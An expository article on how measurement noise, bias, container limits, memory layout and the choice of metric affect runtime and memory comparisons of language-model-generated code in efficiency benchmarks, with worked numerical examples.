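# Measurement noise in runtime and memory comparisons of generated code

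## What is compared when generated code is timed

Two programs that both do a task correctly can differ greatly in runtime and memory use. To find out which is more efficient, a researcher runs both on the same inputs and compares the measurements. The measured difference depends on the programs themselves, but also on the state of the machine during the run and the choice of metric and inputs. Efficiency benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks with tests and ready-made solutions, repeat this comparison over many tasks and use the results to score language models.

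The surroundings seem to account for the whole runtime difference between two solutions to task 509 of the Mercury benchmark. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, collected Python tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and solutions submitted by its users, then timed the solutions on their own machines. For task 509, the benchmark contains one ordinary solution and one labeled "faster". The second uses the same algorithm but puts the conditional statements in a different order and uses `elif`, Python's keyword for "else if". Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, ran each version 30 times as part of an audit of four benchmarks. A Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of runtimes tends to lie below another, gave p = 0.18. Two equally fast programs would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction,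 in about 18 of 100 such experiments, so p is well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This does not prove that the two solutions are equally fast, but the code gives no reason to expect a difference either, and Le and colleagues attribute the label to measurement noise.

Noise could produce such a label. Mercury has 18.4 solutions per task on average, and Le and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that time each program only once. If someone timed 18 copies of the same program once each, on a machine where runtimes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, the gap between the fastest and slowest copies would average about 18% of the mean runtime. Anyone who ranked the copies by runtime would mistake that gap for a difference in quality.

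### From a prompt to a ratio

Le and colleagues formally describe a benchmark task as having four parts: a plain-language description, a set of tests, a baseline and a reference solution. The *baseline* is the program to which the generated code is compared; several papers call it the canonical solution. The *reference solution* is an optimised program that the benchmark's makers supply to show that the task can be done faster. Generated code does not have to beat the reference solution. But if the reference solution is not measurably faster than the baseline, a model that finds the same improvement will get no credit for it.

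With the usual settings, a model samples its output, so the program it writes from a description is one of many it might have written. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, took ten samples per task on their benchmark EvalPerf and scored the correct ones from 0 to 100 for efficiency. For the base version of CodeLlama-70B, the best sample on each task averaged 84.8 and the worst 65.8. They counted machine instructions, which hardly vary between runs of the same program, so this gap comes from differences between the programs, and re-running them would not remove it.

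Next the researcher runs the tests and drops any program that fails. This changes which tasks remain in the comparison. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, noticed that open-source models with lower pass rates tended to look more efficient, because the few tasks they solved were the easy ones, where efficient code is easier to write. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two models only on the tasks that both solve. If the tests are weak, a wrong program that skips part of the work can also pass and look fast.

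A *harness*, the software that loads the code, feeds it inputs and starts and stops the clock, then runs the surviving programs. The measured time depends on what the clock covers. In Mercury it covers the creation of the solution object and the test cases, but not the loading of libraries or the clean-up afterwards. A harness that times the whole process would include all of these. The result also depends on how many calls are timed. In *Microbenchmarks in Java, C# and C*, Sestoft (2026) timed a single call of a small Java method and got between 2,250 and 2,916 nanoseconds. When he timed 100 million calls and divided by that number, he got about 1.9 nanoseconds per call. The single-call timing had probably measured the compilation of the method rather than its work. A harness also needs a time limit, which is 30 seconds in Mercury and 10 in EffiBench. If a program reaches the limit, its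 measured time is only a lower bound on its runtime.

The harness usually measures runtime as wall-clock time, the real time between the start and end of a run, including any time the program spent waiting while the processor did something else. It can instead measure CPU time (the time the processor spent executing the program) or instruction count (the number of machine instructions the processor completed for the program). For memory, the usual metric is peak usage, the most memory the process held at any moment. Two programs can rank differently on different metrics without any measurement error, so a claim that one is "more efficient" is incomplete without the metric.

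Researchers who run a program several times summarise the results, for example by their mean, but the number of runs is often small. Le and colleagues count one run per program in EffiBench and Mercury, five in EvalPerf, and six in Enamel, another benchmark of Python functions. With only one run, a researcher cannot tell how much the result would change if the program were run again.

The last step is to divide one runtime by the other. *Speedup* is the runtime of the baseline divided by the runtime of the program under test, so a speedup of 2 means that the new program takes half as long. Huang and colleagues report the inverse ratio: code from GPT-4 took on average 3.12 times as long as their baselines. A single program with that ratio would have a speedup of about 0.32.

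How much a speedup or memory ratio means depends on the baseline. Huang and colleagues describe their baseline solutions as optimal in time and memory, but they began by collecting the solutions with the most stars in LeetCode's discussion forum, where users may give stars for a clear explanation as much as for a fast program. *EffiBench-X* (2025), which covers six programming languages, uses human experts' solutions and translations of them that preserve the algorithm, and keeps only those that pass correctness tests and stay within efficiency limits. These checks screen out slow programs but do not establish that the remaining ones are the fastest available. A speedup of 1.2 is a weaker achievement over a merely acceptable program than over a highly tuned one.

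### Noise, bias and growth

*Noise* is the variation between repeated measurements of the same program on the same input. It arises because the operating system schedules work differently each time, background processes come and go, and the processor's caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) hold different contents. It is usually measured by the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, which some papers call the relative standard deviation. A CV applies only to the program and measuring set-up it came from. When Sestoft timed his small Java method in ten measurements of 100 million calls each, the mean was 1.8 nanoseconds and the standard deviation 0.023, a CV of about 1.3%. When each measurement covered only two calls, the mean was 239.5 and the standard deviation 457.91, a CV of 191%.

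*Bias* is a measurement error that consistently favours one program, and more runs do not reduce it. An early version of Sestoft's harness called the method 100 million times but never used the result, and he got 0.3 nanoseconds per call in all three runs. The figure was wrong, probably because the compiler had deleted the loop, which had no effect. If a harness used the baseline's result but discarded the generated program's, the generated program would appear about six times faster every time, and a significance test would find the difference significant.

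*Asymptotic growth* describes how a program's work increases with the size of its input, n. A program is O(n) if, from some size onwards, its number of steps stays below a fixed multiple of n, and O(n²) if it stays below a fixed multiple of n². When the steps grow in proportion to these bounds, doubling a large input doubles the first program's work and quadruples the second's. The notation ignores constant factors and does not describe behavior on small inputs.

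Huang and colleagues give an example of two programs that merge two sorted lists. The program from GitHub's Copilot joins the lists and sorts the result with bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring elements and is O(n²) in the combined length. GPT-4's program goes through both lists once, taking the smaller element each time, which is O(n). In the task's example, each list has four elements, so Copilot's program makes 28 comparisons and GPT-4's makes at most 7. With 10,000 elements in total, the counts are about 50 million and at most 9,999.

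A comparison can miss a real difference in two ways. The noise may be larger than the difference, so that the slower program sometimes comes out ahead, or the inputs may be too small for the difference to appear. Le and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an O(n³) algorithm and an O(n²) replacement at n = 4, where both finish within microseconds and even a nearly noise-free clock would show a negligible gap. More runs help with noise, but the second problem requires larger inputs.

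Liu and colleagues ran each of their collected solutions five times on a desktop computer with no unnecessary processes running, and found that shorter runs tended to have a larger coefficient of variation (CV). Tiny inputs therefore tend to both shrink the runtime difference between solutions and increase the relative noise.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a baseline function takes 2 ms and a generated version takes 1 ms, so the function's true speedup is 2. The harness starts a fresh process for each program and times the whole process, including 50 ms of start-up.

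| What the clock covers | Baseline | Generated version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function alone, one call | 2 ms | 1 ms | 2.00 |
| The whole process, one call | 52 ms | 51 ms | 1.02 |
| The whole process, 1,000 calls | 2,050 ms | 1,050 ms | 1.95 |

If the noise in the middle row has a CV of 5%, the runtime of each program has a standard deviation of about 2.6 ms. The difference between one run of each program then has a standard deviation of about 3.6 ms, more than three times the 1 ms that separates the programs. If the noise is normal and independent, the slower program appears faster in about 39% of single-run comparisons, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging 30 runs of each program reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 ms, which is still too large to tell reliably which program is faster.

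Suppose now that the researcher does 10,000 runs. The noise almost disappears, and the measured speedup settles at 1.02. This is correct for the whole process, but as an estimate of the function's speedup it is badly biased towards "no difference", because start-up time is included in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

Calling the function 1,000 times within one process fixes both faults. The difference is now one second and the scatter is about 115 ms, so a single run of each would almost certainly rank them correctly. Repetition does not help if the input is too small. Each merge of two four-element lists still takes 28 comparisons in one version and 7 in the other, and repeating it 1,000 times does not show what happens at 10,000 elements.

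### Why the question arises for language models

Researchers time generated code to compare the models, prompts and training methods that produced it. Du and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to write faster code. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the fastest known solution, and in direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of a faster and a slower one. On their efficiency score, which runs from 0 to 100, direct preference optimisation took CodeLlama-34B from 42.40 to 63.94 and StarCoder2-7B from 40.37 to 40.56. Timing noise is unlikely to explain the first change, though much of that change must come from correctness, since failed programs score zero and the share of tasks solved rose from 52.4% to 70.6%. The second change is so small that it means little without an estimate of the noise. Du and colleagues did repeat the evaluation 50 times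 for three StarCoder2 models to see how much the scores varied. Noise can also affect the training itself here, because measured runtime decides which solution counts as the fastest, and an unusually fast run can lead the model to learn from an ordinary program.

Comparing prompts raises the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues asked models for a fast implementation and found no consistent or noticeable gain over a plain request. Their finding deserves some confidence because they counted instructions and compared models on the same tasks. With single timings, a mixed result like this would be hard to tell from noise.

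A comparison can be doubtful for reasons other than noise, such as when the two averages cover different tasks. Huang and colleagues report that code from GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 3.18 to 3.40 times the baseline's runtime between two versions of the model, while its pass rate rose from 42.3% to 49.3%. They ran each program once, but independent noise should largely cancel in an average over more than four hundred solved tasks. The newer version solved about seventy more tasks. If those were harder, as their observation about weaker models suggests, its average ratio could rise even if its code was no slower on any task that both versions solved.

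## Controlling timing variance on shared and containerised machines

Researchers who evaluate generated code often run it in containers on rented servers, because the code is untrusted and there is a lot of it. There, the program under test shares hardware with other programs, and the researchers control few of the settings that affect its speed. The resulting error is partly noise and partly bias, and only changing the set-up removes the bias.

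### Where the variation comes from

When there are more running processes than processor cores, the operating system switches between them, and the wall-clock time of the program under test includes the time it spends waiting. While it waits, another process fills the caches with its own data, so the program must fetch its data from main memory again when it resumes. A 2 ms pause adds 2% to a 100 ms run and 200% to a 1 ms run, which is one reason short runs have a larger CV.

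A rented virtual machine adds a second layer of scheduling. The *hypervisor*, the software that divides a physical server among virtual machines, can take a core from one of them and give it to another. The Linux term for the lost time is "steal". Where the hypervisor reports steal, a harness can log it and flag the affected runs.

Programs on different cores usually share the largest cache and the connection to main memory, so a neighbour that reads through large arrays pushes other programs' data out of the cache and uses up memory bandwidth. A program that works on a few kilobytes slows down little, while one that scans a large table can slow down a lot, so a busy neighbour can change the ratio between two programs' times as well as the times themselves. *Duet Benchmarking* (Bulej and colleagues, 2020) states that virtualisation cannot entirely remove this interference. *Beauty and the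 beast* (Klinaku, Rapp and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier report of slowdowns of up to 16-fold on virtual machines, caused by neighbours, the hypervisor and the sale of more virtual cores than the server had.

Two programs can share one core. With *hyper-threading*, a core appears to the operating system as two processors, but both use the same arithmetic units and innermost caches, so each runs more slowly when the other is busy. The "virtual CPU" that a cloud provider sells is often one of these hardware threads rather than a whole core.

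The processor's clock frequency also changes, rising when few cores are busy and falling when many are busy or the chip heats up. A computation that needs a fixed number of clock cycles takes 25% longer at 3.2 GHz than at 4.0 GHz. Algorithmica's *Getting Accurate Results*, a practical guide to benchmarking, identifies these fluctuations as usually the main source of noise for programs limited by computation.

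A program's first run is often slower than later ones because its data is not yet in the caches and, in languages such as Java, a compiler translates frequently used code into machine code while the program is running. In *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud*, Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner (2019) discarded ten one-second warm-up rounds before timing each Java function, and still warned that this might be too few for some functions. Warm-up biases a comparison when the same program always runs first. For example, if that program is the baseline, only its measured time includes loading shared libraries from disk, which makes the generated program look faster than it is.

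### Memory layout as a source of bias

The position of a program's code and data in memory also affects its speed. A processor fetches memory in fixed blocks, and a short loop that fits into one block can run faster than the same loop spread over two. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether such differences in layout can change the outcome of a comparison. They measured the speedup from compiling 12 C programs with gcc's optimisation level O3 instead of O2, using lightly loaded machines. Between measurements they changed two details that ought not to matter: the link order, which is the order in which the build tool joins the compiled files into one executable, and the size of the UNIX environment, a block of text settings that the operating system loads into memory before the program starts.

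Link order and environment size could each change whether O3 appeared faster than O2. For perlbench, some link orders made O3 look at least 7% slower than O2, and others made it look at least 8% faster. For lbm, O3 ranged from 12% slower to 9% faster as the researchers lengthened an environment variable that the program never used. Each perlbench figure came from five runs per version, with narrow confidence intervals. A researcher with only one of these set-ups could therefore have been very confident in the wrong conclusion, and extra runs would only have made the wrong figure more precise.

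Giving the O2 and O3 versions the same link order and environment size within each comparison did not help, because a given layout can happen to suit one version better than the other.

Mytkowicz and colleagues traced the environment's effect on timing to the position of the stack, the area where a program keeps its local variables. The environment lies next to the stack, so adding bytes to it moves the stack and changes how the variables line up with the hardware's blocks. When the researchers fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of its memory. They could not find a layout that was good in every case, since the best link order for perlbench on one processor was not the best on another. Averaging over programs did not remove the variation either, as the mean speedup of all 12 programs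 still varied by 7% across 66 layouts.

These percentages come from C programs on processors of the 2000s and do not carry over to generated Python, but the mechanism still applies because a Python interpreter is a compiled program with a stack. A harness could introduce the bias unintentionally, for example by storing file names of different lengths, such as `baseline` and `model_generated_solution`, in an environment variable.

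Deliberately varying the layout can counter this bias. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 set-ups, and estimated the speedup from O3 at 1.007 ± 0.003. A simpler approach, which covers part of the problem, uses a security feature on many Linux systems that starts the stack of each new process at a random address. The researchers had switched this feature off to make their runs repeatable. A harness that leaves it on and starts a new process for every run turns some of the layout bias into noise, which averages out. The bias from the order of the code inside the executable remains, because that order stays the same.

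### What a container isolates

A *container* is a group of processes with its own file system, process list and network. It fixes the versions of the interpreter and libraries, which removes one difference between machines, and the operating system can limit its memory and CPU time. But containers on the same machine share the operating-system kernel, including its scheduler, as well as the physical caches, memory bandwidth and clock frequency. A virtual machine has its own kernel but shares the same hardware. Reichelt, Jung and van Hoorn (2024), in *Overhead Measurement Noise in Different Runtime Environments*, cite a study in which containers isolated processor-bound work well when the processor had spare capacity, but isolated file and network work less well.

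The limits themselves can distort a timing. The Linux kernel enforces a hard CPU limit as a quota per period. With a limit of half a processor, a container can typically use up to 50 ms of CPU time in each 100 ms period. When it has used up the quota, the kernel pauses it until the next period begins, which is called *throttling*. If a single-threaded program starts at the beginning of a period and needs 50 ms of CPU time, it finishes in 50 ms. If it needs 60 ms, it runs for 50 ms, waits for 50 ms and runs for another 10 ms, taking 110 ms in total.

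| CPU time needed | True ratio | Wall-clock time | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms and 60 ms | 1.20 | 50 ms and 110 ms | 2.20 |
| 60 ms and 100 ms | 1.67 | 110 ms and 150 ms | 1.36 |
| 500 ms and 600 ms | 1.20 | 950 ms and 1,150 ms | 1.21 |

Throttling can exaggerate a difference in runtime, as in the first row, or hide part of it, as in the second. When programs run through many periods, the ratio of their runtimes is nearly right, although both measured runtimes are almost twice as long as they should be. The distortion is therefore worst for the short programs that are common in function-level benchmarks.

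The measured time also depends on when the program starts within a period. If the 60 ms program starts 30 ms before the end of a period with its full quota available, it uses 30 ms of that quota and 30 ms of the next, and finishes in 60 ms without a pause. With random starting moments, its time varies between 60 and 110 ms and averages 77.5 ms, while the 50 ms program always takes 50 ms. Repeated runs would then settle on a ratio of 1.55, still well above the true ratio of 1.2. Throttling is also hard to predict from the program alone, because the interpreter's start-up uses part of the same quota before timing begins, and four busy threads use up 50 ms of CPU time in 12.5 ms.

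### Resource limits and coding scores

Container limits can also determine whether a program or a model counts as successful. A program that needs 8 seconds of CPU time takes about 16 seconds in a container limited to half a processor, so it would fail under a 10-second limit such as the one in EffiBench.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how container resource limits, mostly on memory, affected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In this benchmark, a model installs software, writes programs and runs tests inside a container over many steps. Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The strictest gave each container exactly the CPU and memory that the benchmark recommends and killed any container that exceeded those amounts, while the loosest had no upper limit. The model solved 6 percentage points more of the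 tasks with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

Looser resource limits raised the success rate by reducing infrastructure errors and by making the tasks easier. Between the strictest setting and one with three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than noise (p = 0.40), because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra resources let the model install large packages or run memory-intensive tests. In a second experiment, on 227 problems from SWE-bench, which consists of issues from real software projects, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did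 not test other companies' models rigorously.

These are success rates, not timings, but they affect any later efficiency comparison. A tight memory limit removes programs that use a lot of memory before anyone can time them, so two laboratories with different limits compare different sets of programs. Anthropic recommends stating two figures for each task, the guaranteed allocation and the limit at which the container is killed, with a gap between them for brief peaks. Infrastructure problems can also remove whole tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of such problems.

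### How much timings vary in practice

Laaber and colleagues measured the variation of microbenchmarks, which time one small piece of code. They took 19 from four open-source projects in Java and Go, chosen to include both stable and unstable ones. In 2017 they ran them on nine types of virtual machine from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and on a physical server rented from IBM. They rented 50 instances of each virtual machine type and ran each benchmark on every instance in ten trials of 50 measurements. The coefficient of variation (CV) over all measurements of one benchmark on one machine type ranged from 0.03% to 100.68%.

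The high coefficients of variation (CVs) had several causes. One benchmark of the logging library Log4j2 took only tens of nanoseconds, and its CV was between 77% and 88% everywhere, even on the physical server. A benchmark of the database etcd had a CV of 4% on one Amazon machine type and 101% on one of Microsoft's, mainly because the Microsoft instances differed from one another. In a third case, instances rented as the same product fell into a fast and a slow group because they ran on two versions of a processor with different clock speeds.

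Henning, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?*, found far less variation in a larger workload. They ran a stream-processing application, which handles a continuous flow of records, 2,366 times on 124 days in 2024, using clusters of ten virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Each run lasted 15 minutes, and they averaged throughput after discarding the first three. The CV was just under 3.7% in the main configuration, 3.1% in a European region and 2.9% on machines with a different processor architecture. Throughput was lowest around noon and highest between 3 and 6 in the morning, a difference of 2.15%, and it was 2.52% higher on Saturdays than on Wednesdays. Fewer than 0.2% of runs were extreme outliers, and the slowest was 42% below the mean.

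Earlier studies disagree about such daily patterns. *Patterns in the Chaos* (Leitner and Cito, 2014) measured 82 configurations on four clouds six times a day for about a month each, and Henning and colleagues summarise its result as no clear effect of the hour or the weekday. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of the Performance Variability of Virtual Machines* (Baresi, Dolci and colleagues, 2023) found recurring patterns in data from 2020, with models that predicted the time of day or the weekday from the measurements about twice as accurately as chance. Henning and colleagues also cite a study in which cloud functions, small programs that the provider starts on request, took up to 15% longer to run during working hours. A pattern of 2% is easy to miss in a month of noisy data, so the negative result is weak evidence against the later findings.

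Shared machines are sometimes less noisy than dedicated ones. Reichelt and colleagues ran a benchmark of monitoring software on GitHub Actions, which runs jobs on virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, and on four physical computers. The coefficient of variation was 1.97% on GitHub's machines, 0.87% on a newer desktop and 1.55% on an older one, but 2.52% on the project's own server and 4.11% on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They calculated that ten restarts of the benchmark, with error rates of 1%, could detect a change of 4.41% on GitHub's machines and 1.94% on the newer desktop. GitHub's machines also slowed down more with each added thread than the older desktop did. The researchers warn that GitHub can change its hardware at any time.

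Klinaku and colleagues studied how timing varies with the other containers on a machine. They used seven identical virtual machines in a Kubernetes cluster, where software distributes containers across machines. Each virtual machine held between 7 and 17 groups of containers. On every machine they repeatedly ran a program designed to use the processor for 50, 200 or 1,000 ms. Individual times were up to 40% above or below the target, and the coefficient of variation (CV) fell from about 17% at 50 ms to 6% at 1,000 ms. Machines with more containers or a higher CPU load tended to have a higher CV, but the association was moderate and rests on seven machines, all of them mostly idle. Some of the variation may also come from the program itself, which re-estimated in each run how many computing steps would fill the required time.

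Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the researchers counted as a single measurement. Henning and colleagues average 12 minutes of work by a whole cluster, so a brief disturbance barely changes the result. Laaber and colleagues take much shorter measurements and pool them across 50 instances, so their CV also includes differences between machines. The cloud provider matters too. Henning and colleagues tested only Amazon, and Laaber and colleagues found that Amazon machines in 2017 were often nearly as stable as the physical server. A generated function that runs for a few milliseconds is much more like a microbenchmark than a stream-processing cluster, so a researcher who times such functions cannot assume a CV below 4% and has to measure it on the machine being used.

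### Controls on the machine

The simplest control is to time one program at a time. This stops the harness's own jobs from competing for caches and memory bandwidth, and it keeps the clock frequency steadier. However, thirty one-second runs of each program in 1,000 pairs take almost 17 hours in sequence, compared with about one hour on 16 cores. The correctness tests can still run in parallel, since only the timing requires an otherwise idle machine. On a rented server, other customers' jobs may still be running unless the researcher pays for a whole physical machine.

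The next step is to pin the program to one core, so that the scheduler cannot move it to another whose caches hold none of its data. Pinning does not reserve the core, so other processes must also be kept off it. Its second hardware thread must be kept idle too, or disabled by switching off hyper-threading. Either option leaves up to half of the hardware threads unused. Pinning to one core does not suit programs with several threads, which need several cores, and inside a virtual machine it fixes only the virtual core.

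Fixing the clock frequency removes the speed changes caused by heat and load. It makes every program slower than at the highest frequency, and it can slightly shift the ratio between two programs because main memory does not slow down along with the processor. Many rented machines do not allow users to fix the frequency. Laaber and colleagues tried to switch off frequency scaling on IBM's physical server and found that the setting had no effect.

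Removing the hard CPU limit, or setting it at least as high as the number of threads that can run at once, avoids throttling. Alternatively, restricting the container to a fixed set of cores limits its CPU use without pausing it. An untrusted program can still use those cores fully, so the harness needs a time limit. Linux counts the periods in which it throttled a container, and a count of zero after a run means the quota did not affect the result.

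Each run should also start in a fresh process. Otherwise the second program inherits what the first left behind, such as loaded libraries, compiled code or fragmented memory. A new process adds start-up time and loses the benefits of warm-up, so a harness that measures warmed-up speed has to repeat the warm-up in every process.

### Running both programs in mixed order

Even with these precautions, a machine's speed can drift over minutes or hours. The last control is to run both programs on the same machine, in alternating or random order, so that the drift affects them equally.

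If a machine slows by 0.1 ms with every run, the order of runs can make two identical 100 ms programs appear to differ. If the harness runs A 30 times and then B 30 times, A averages 101.55 ms and B averages 104.55 ms, so B appears 3% slower. If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 2 ms, this gap is more than five times its standard error and would be statistically significant. Running each program 60 times would double the gap to 6 ms if the drift continued. Alternating A and B reduces the gap to 0.1 ms, and repeating the order A, B, B, A eliminates it.

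With strict alternation, a background job that runs during every second run would always disturb the same program. Random order avoids this. In *randomised multiple interleaved trials*, which Abedi and Brecht proposed in 2017, each round runs every program once in a newly shuffled order. *ElastiBench* (2024) uses this procedure so that the effects of order average out. The procedure adds little overhead, mainly extra switching between programs and a harness that records which run belongs to which round.

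Laaber and colleagues' comparisons of benchmarks with themselves show how much the shared machine contributes to measurement noise. In these *A/A tests*, any difference found is a false alarm. For a benchmark from the text-indexing library bleve, they used five trials per side and tested whether the confidence intervals of the two means overlapped. When the two sides came from different instances, 35% to 85% of the comparisons on the cloud machines gave a false alarm, compared with 3% to 13% when both sides came from randomly chosen trials on the same instance. With five instances and five trials per side on each, the false-alarm rate was at most 5% for 189 of the 190 combinations of benchmark and machine type.

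A benchmark that times its baseline once and compares new programs with the stored time has the same problem as the comparison across instances, because all the baseline runs come first, perhaps months earlier and on different hardware. Timing the baseline again next to each new program doubles the work but removes this bias.

The absolute speed measured on one machine may not be typical. When Henning and colleagues ran three repetitions on the same cluster, the median lay between 6.4% below and 5.2% above the long-term mean in 95% of cases. With a newly created cluster for each repetition, the range narrowed to between 4.6% below and 4.5% above. A comparison can run both programs side by side on one machine, then repeat the whole procedure on others. *ElastiBench* warns that even a statistically significant change of 3% to 10% in the cloud may not be real, so agreement between several machines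 is better evidence than further runs on the first.

Duet benchmarking runs both versions at the same time in the same environment. *AdapBench* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the effect of cloud variability, since a disturbance then affects both programs together. However, the two programs also compete for cache and memory bandwidth, and one that uses a lot of memory may slow the other more than itself.

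## Choosing between wall-clock time, CPU time and instruction counts

Most disturbances on a shared machine lengthen a run without changing what the program computes. A researcher can reduce these disturbances or choose a metric that they affect less. CPU time excludes periods when the program was not running, and an instruction count does not measure time at all. Both usually vary less than wall-clock time, but they are further from what a user notices, and even a very steady metric can rank two programs in the wrong order.

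### How to obtain each metric

To measure wall-clock time, the harness reads a clock before and after the run and subtracts. It should use a *monotonic* clock, which only moves forward, because the time-of-day clock can jump when the computer corrects it. The result includes time spent waiting for files or the network.

The operating system measures CPU time by adding up the time each process spends on a core. Linux divides it into user time, for the program's own code, and system time, for work the kernel does for the program, such as reading a file. CPU time excludes pauses, including those from throttling, but it includes delays from cache interference, because the program still occupies the core while it waits for data from main memory.

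Instruction counts usually come from *hardware performance counters*, processor registers that go up by one each time a certain event occurs. Linux gives access to them through the perf_event interface and the perf command-line tool. Liu and colleagues chose perf_event for EvalPerf partly because it slows programs down far less than a simulator does. The count includes only *retired* instructions, whose results the processor kept. It excludes instructions that the processor started but discarded after wrongly predicting which way the program would go.

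Simulators are the alternative to counters. Cachegrind runs a program on a simulated processor and counts its instructions. The simulator gem5 models a whole computer, including the caches and main memory, and calculates how long the program would take on it. Both are much slower than running the program directly.

### The CPU-time equation

Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, a benchmark of 756 Python tasks, compare solutions by instruction count. They justify this with an equation from a textbook by Patterson and Hennessy:

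CPU time = instructions × cycles per instruction × cycle time

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, which lasts a third of a nanosecond at 3 GHz. The number of cycles per instruction is an average over the run, and it can be below one because a modern core can complete several instructions in the same cycle.

The equation also separates the sources of noise on a shared machine. A change in clock frequency alters the cycle time. Another workload that fills the cache or shares the core raises the number of cycles per instruction. A pause by the scheduler adds to wall-clock time but not to CPU time, except through the cache misses that follow it. None of these affects the number of instructions that a single-threaded program executes if it does the same work each time.

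### How stable the metrics are

Peng and colleagues measured instruction counts and execution times for the correct solutions supplied with four collections of Python tasks. They ran each solution 12 times, discarded the highest and lowest measurements, and calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) of the other ten. For the short functions in HumanEval and MBPP, the average CVs were 5.65% and 5.31% for execution time and 0.005% and 0.004% for instruction counts. For the complete programs in Code Contests and APPS, they were 2.37% and 2.47% for execution time and 0.003% in both cases for instruction counts. Discarding the extremes makes both metrics look steadier than they are. It lowers the CV by about a quarter if the noise is normally distributed, and by more if a few runs are very slow, but it cannot explain a difference of several hundredfold between the metrics.

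Running time also varies much more than instruction count for C++ programs from programming competitions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, ran each program five times and found an average variation of 12% in running time and about 0.03% in instruction count. They believe most of the timing noise came from reading input, since many of the programs read thousands of kilobytes.

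The gap in noise between time and instruction counts depends on how carefully the researcher measures time. In *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* (2022), Tratt ran a small awk program 30 times for each metric. On a laptop running on battery with a web browser open, the mean time was 7.391 ± 0.260 seconds (99% confidence interval), a CV of about 7%. With the laptop plugged in and the browser suspended, it was 6.561 ± 0.052 seconds. On a mostly idle server, it was 0.950 ± 0.002 seconds. The instruction count on that server was 12,229,930,650 ± 8,701, so relative to the mean, its interval was still about 3,000 times narrower than the interval for time.

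Neither Peng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report CPU time separately, so their figures do not show how much of the gap using it would close. CPU time can also vary for identical code. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found two identical submissions in CodeNet, a public collection of competition programs, whose recorded CPU times differed by a factor of 2.44.

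### PIE and the gem5 simulator

PIE is a dataset of more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs in which the second program is a faster version of the first by the same programmer. Shypula and colleagues kept a pair only if the second program took at least 10% less time. To check whether ordinary timing was reliable enough for this rule, they ran an A/A test, which compares each program with itself, on 500 pairs using Hyperfine, which times a program over repeated runs. The average speedup should have been 1, but it was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs had a speedup of 1.91.

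Part of the excess over 1 comes from averaging ratios, since speedups of 2 and 0.5 cancel out but average 1.25. The spread is the more serious problem because, with noise this large, many unchanged programs would pass the 10% rule, and a model trained on the pairs would learn from edits that had no effect.

The figure of 1.91 is the speedup among the most extreme 5% of pairs, measured with a tool that repeats its runs. Peng and colleagues later cite it incorrectly as the most by which two single measurements of a program can differ. Single runs could differ by more, and most pairs differed by much less.

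Because of this result, Shypula and colleagues measured every program in gem5, set up to imitate an Intel Skylake processor. A deterministic program gets exactly the same simulated time in every run, and other researchers can reproduce that time without owning the processor. Unlike an instruction count, simulated time also reflects cache misses and wrongly predicted branches. This took more than 42.8 million simulations. The researchers also had to stop simulations after two minutes, and they warn that a different limit could change the results.

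Yang and colleagues object that gem5 is slow and may not reflect performance on a physical machine. A simulator also does not remove the layout bias that Mytkowicz and colleagues found. If it loads the same executable at the same addresses every time, every run has the same favorable or unfavorable layout, so the results look exact despite the bias.

### Why fewer instructions can take longer

Peng and colleagues say that the instruction count is the only factor in the equation that depends on the program, and that the other two depend on the machine. They conclude that if two programs run on the same machine, the one with more instructions is less efficient. This would follow if both programs needed the same number of cycles per instruction, but that number also depends on the program.

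Suppose program A executes 1.0 billion instructions at 0.5 cycles each, and program B executes 0.8 billion at 2.0 cycles each. At 3 GHz, A takes 0.17 seconds and B takes 0.53. B executes 20% fewer instructions but takes 3.2 times as long. Judging speed by instruction count would wrongly favor B, and repeating the count would not reveal the mistake, because the count is a biased measure of time here.

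Cache misses are a common reason why programs with similar instruction counts take different amounts of time. Two C programs can add up the same large table of numbers, one row by row and the other column by column, with almost the same number of instructions. C stores each row in one continuous stretch of memory, so the row-by-row program uses every number in each block that the processor fetches, while the column-by-column program may use only one before moving on. An instruction waits a few cycles for data in the innermost cache but can wait hundreds for data in main memory.

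Branches affect running time because the processor predicts which way each one will go and starts work on that path. A wrong prediction typically wastes ten to twenty cycles. A binary search needs few instructions because it halves the remaining range at every step, but its comparisons are hard to predict. On a short array, a linear scan can execute more instructions and still finish sooner.

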